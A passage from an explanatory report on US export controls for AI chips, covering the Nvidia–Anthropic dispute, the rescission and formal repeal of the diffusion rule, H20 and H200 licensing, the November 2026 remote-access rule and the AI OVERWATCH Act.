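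Huang made his "no evidence" remark after he knew the government was investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and at most six weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he had learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia's inspectors later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at all the boxes of equipment in its data centres, and Nvidia ended its sales in June 2025. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion, he answered that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. That may be true, but his belief about one customer does not support the claim that there was no evidence of any chip being diverted.

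### The checks Nvidia announced

On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the government's new rules on remote access worldwide. It created a chief compliance officer position that will report to both Huang and the board.

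Location checks address smuggling better than searching for hidden parcels would, because most large schemes depend on a false statement about where servers will be used. A neocloud whose chips stop reporting would at least have to explain why. But Fleet Intelligence covers only a little over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, whereas Chinese companies reportedly ordered 1.3 million H20s in early 2025 alone. The new requirement also applies to neoclouds but not to every foreign buyer, so a shell company posing as another kind of business might escape it.

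### Would controls hand China's market to Huawei?

Huang's wider argument against the controls is that they help Huawei, whether or not the smuggling is real. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, which gives Huawei money and technical feedback. Chinese developers then write their programs for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, the Nvidia software on which much AI work relies. Once Huawei has those customers and programs, it can sell its chips and the software for them to other countries.

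In May 2025, Huang called the controls "a failure", and Dyos (2025) reported that Nvidia's market share had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office. Huang said Chinese researchers would simply use the second-best chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025). He made much the same case to Congress in December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him warning against repeating the mistake of 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

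The fall in market share is a real drawback of the controls, but Nvidia's strongest argument is about software. Developers rarely rewrite working programs without a reason, and before the controls few Chinese developers had a reason to leave CUDA. According to Anthropic's April comment, DeepSeek reportedly judged that Chinese chips and software were years from offering a viable alternative. That supports the controls for a few years but gives no assurance after that.

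Three facts weaken Huang's argument. Huawei has been limited mainly by production rather than demand, so extra orders that it cannot fill do not help it. China was going to support its own chip industry anyway, with a projected $76 billion for the supply chain in 2025 and 2026. US permission also does not reopen the Chinese market by itself. EconoTimes reports that when Nvidia had US licences to sell H200s to China in 2026, Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all of them.

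Huang also overstated what the diffusion rule would do elsewhere. He told members of Congress in the spring of 2025 that it would force the American chip industry to "retreat from the rest of the world". The rule would have cost Nvidia sales and given some countries a reason to consider Huawei's chips, but it left sales to Tier 1 countries almost unrestricted and would have let vetted companies build large data centres in Tier 2.

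Amodei's answer is mainly about timing. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. If so, Huawei's gains would come too late to matter much. He also rejected the idea that America wins by spreading its technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

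Amodei has since held to this position, saying in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *英偉達設限防芯片外流 Anthropic籲收緊對華管制* (Harry, 2026) reported that by November he also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American AI data centres remotely and from copying advanced American technology.

The two men therefore disagree less about Huawei than about how soon AI will become decisive. If that happens within two or three years, losing market share in China matters little compared with keeping a lead. If it takes fifteen, the United States may have helped create a strong competitor in exchange for a temporary advantage.

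### What "almost everything" referred to

At the VivaTech fair in Paris on 11 June 2025, Huang said that he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* that Huang was answering a question about jobs. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Even so, news coverage often treats Huang's remark as part of the chip dispute.

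Huang said Amodei believed that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. According to Huang, Amodei saw the job losses as another reason for only Anthropic to build it. Huang argued that safe development happens in the open and that more productive companies hire more people.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. On the *Big Technology* podcast in late July, Amodei called Huang's account of his views an "outrageous lie". Huang's third charge is exaggerated, since Amodei spoke of half of entry-level office jobs, not everyone's job. His first has a little truth in it, because rules that are costly to follow tend to favour companies that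 are already large, but a transparency standard would fall far short of creating a monopoly.

### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia had a large financial interest in selling chips to China. The H20 licence requirement led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and $10.5 billion in lost revenue, according to *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion, but in the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

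Anthropic's interest was less direct. Controls leave its Chinese competitors with less compute and, while chips are scarce, leave more chips for buyers elsewhere. TechSpot made both points in 2025. But Anthropic also used Nvidia's chips, so it was starting a dispute with a supplier.

Nvidia and Anthropic became partners on 18 November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia systems, with an option to contract for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity. Anthropic still wanted the government to restrict Nvidia's sales, and Amodei published the comparison with North Korea two months later.

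## Why was the diffusion rule dropped, and what became of Anthropic's requests?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, ordered enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and BIS promised to issue a replacement later.

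BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. In the first, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, which forbids dealing in goods made or exported in breach of the controls. The penalties include prison and the loss of export privileges, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS at first said that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but it softened this within days. The second piece, summarised by the law firm Reed Smith (2025), covered chips used to train AI models. Exporters might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer's models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In the third, BIS explained how to spot buyers who might divert chips.

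Most of this guidance depends on what the seller knows, and smugglers set up shell companies to keep sellers ignorant. The diffusion rule's caps would have applied regardless of what the seller knew.

### Critics and defenders of the rule

The diplomatic objection had some merit. BIS had put ten EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, although the EU is a single market, and the European Commission complained on the day of the announcement. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2025 that limiting sales to most of the world would push buyers towards non-American suppliers and so weaken American leadership in AI. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warned that Tier 2 countries might gradually move away from American technology.

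Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, defended the rule, arguing that China had few competitive chips to spare for export, that most Tier 2 buyers wanted far fewer than 1,700 H100s, and that vetted American cloud companies could serve much of the remaining demand. The point about China has held up so far, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's. But a country can resent its tier even if it has no other supplier. Anthropic partly conceded this when it asked BIS to let secure Tier 2 countries change tier.

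### Did Nvidia's lobbying decide it?

Nvidia lobbied openly against the rule, and the government's complaint that it burdened companies resembles Nvidia's own. On the day the government announced it was dropping the rule, Huang was in Riyadh during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 advanced chips to the Saudi company Humain.

None of this shows that Nvidia caused the decision. Microsoft and Oracle had also objected, and the new administration was already discarding many of President Biden's AI policies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. With so many opponents, it is impossible to tell from public evidence how much Nvidia influenced the decision. The case for its influence is much stronger for the H20, which the administration allowed back on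 sale soon after Huang met Trump.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

Announcing a rescission did not repeal the rule, because a regulation stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the agency publishes another one that removes it. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had described the planned replacement as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The White House announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the draft, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

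Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then overturn it. Commerce replied that all it had done was begin a process and tell the public how it would use its discretion.

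GAO accepted half of that argument on 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it concluded that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, because the order was final, applied to every company and suspended obligations, including licensing and reporting. The diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

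The decision changed little in practice. GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, and a resolution overturning the order would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. In theory, a later administration could have brought a case over a May 2026 sale as late as May 2031.

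### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The unfinished repeal also caused confusion about the older licence requirement for companies that have a Chinese parent but operate in other countries. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to another section of the export regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied.

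BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did, in guidance that Crowell & Moring (2026) summarised. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese firms had used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200) without licences. Trump officials disputed that the gap had ever existed.

The officials have a good argument. In January 2026, BIS said in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it was keeping its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, which makes sense only if those buyers needed a licence. The 18-month figure is also too high, because the guidance came just over twelve months after the non-enforcement order. Still, a seller looking for an excuse had one for much of that time, and BIS could have removed it with a page of guidance in 2025.

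### The formal repeal

BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after saying it would. The repeal was part of an interim final rule about a different problem, Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month over an affair that raised national security concerns, and returned to the job before the month ended. BIS (2026) described the interim rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for a Commerce Department rule.

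The November rule removed the control on model weights and several of the diffusion rule's licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and its controls still apply worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for a list of countries of concern, which includes the Gulf states.

Two parts of the rule are new. Since 2009, BIS had taken the position that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country:

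12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The second new part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. The requirement is much narrower than the diffusion rule, and buyers in India, Poland and Switzerland, all formerly in Tier 2, no longer face a cap.

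### Keeping the rule in force

The government refused outright Anthropic's request to keep the rule and its deadlines in place during any revision, two weeks after Anthropic published it.

Anthropic had warned that a pause would help Chinese companies stockpile chips. Events matched that warning only loosely, as Chinese companies increasingly rented compute abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. The diffusion rule would have capped chip purchases by many data-centre owners there, though some could have qualified for larger allowances. The caps would probably have slowed the growth in renting, but nobody can say by how much.

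### The H20 and then the H200

The H20 request succeeded for three months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. On 14 July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and linked its return to a trade deal on rare earths, metals that are used in many magnets and come mostly from China. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from these sales and settled for 15%. Huang's access to Trump clearly mattered, although the rare-earth deal gave the administration its own reason to allow the sales.

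The White House published its AI Action Plan nine days after Nvidia's announcement. Anthropic welcomed much of it, including its proposals on power supply and AI safety research, but criticised the H20 reversal. The plan was nearer to Anthropic's view on smuggling, recommending location checks on advanced chips and closer monitoring of where they end up.

Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which did much of what Anthropic had wanted the US government to do. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

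In early December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep advanced chips out of China. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100's processing performance, which is about 6.7 times the H20's, and has faster memory than either chip.

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, at 15,824 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the B200 exceeds the first, at about 36,000 TPP. BIS now included memory bandwidth in its test, as Anthropic's argument about the H20 implied it should, but set the limit high enough that a far better chip than the H20 could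 qualify for review.

The conditions are fairly strict on paper:

- For every two units of a chip that a company ships to customers in the United States, it may ship at most one to China and Macau.
- The exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.
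- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

The first condition protects American supply more than it limits China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, China could receive 500,000. That is ten times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed an ordinary Tier 2 country over three years. Oddly, the policy also meant that a Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but BIS would presume denial if the same company wanted them in Singapore.

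Five days later at Davos, Amodei called the sales a big mistake and first compared them to arming North Korea. Few of the chips seem to have arrived, partly because of Chinese restrictions. The licences may cover far more. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that, according to documents, the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Deliveries could therefore rise quickly if Beijing eased its restrictions.

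### Agreements with other governments

The administration negotiated agreements with other governments one at a time and tied them to investment. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to guard against diversion. In return it could expect a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and, reportedly, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

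The deal's security terms resemble those Anthropic proposed. But Anthropic wanted a requirement, triggered at 50,000 chips, for every country at high risk of smuggling, while the Gulf deals bind only the countries that signed them. Malaysia and Singapore, which appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases, got licence requirements in November 2026 instead.

Commerce moved more slowly than the headlines suggested, waiting until November 2025 to authorise up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for Humain and the Emirati company G42, with security and reporting conditions. Even so, either full allocation has more processing performance than the diffusion rule ordinarily allowed for a whole country.

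Anthropic's April comment also asked that agreements cover users in China who access the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule covers this directly, and probably better than agreements would, because it applies to data centres in every country, including those whose governments would never sign one.

### The threshold and the budget

The no-licence threshold of 1,700 H100s never took effect in practice, so the government had nothing to lower. The rules that replaced it vary by country. A Malaysian-owned company now generally needs a licence for its first H100, which is stricter than anything Anthropic proposed, while an Indian one can buy any number without a licence, as long as it does not pass them on or rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. The new limit for remote use is 758 H100s, less than half the old threshold, and companies cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between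 linked data centres. But the limit works only if the exporter knows who the data centre's customers are, so it has the same weakness as the 2025 guidance.

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for the 2026 fiscal year, from $191 million to $235 million, although the administration had asked for $303 million. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth about ten times the bureau's new budget.

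### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon limit the administration's freedom to decide these questions. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three export-control measures that lawmakers wanted to add, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

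There had been similar lobbying over an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips. Nvidia opposed it, and in December 2025 Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

A year later, on 3 December 2026, the day of Huang's Senate testimony, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill.

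The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes denial for these chips, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from acting alone to reverse the policy, as Trump did with the H20 and the H200. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, so China could still buy a much stronger chip than the one Anthropic wanted controlled in March 2025. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the bill.
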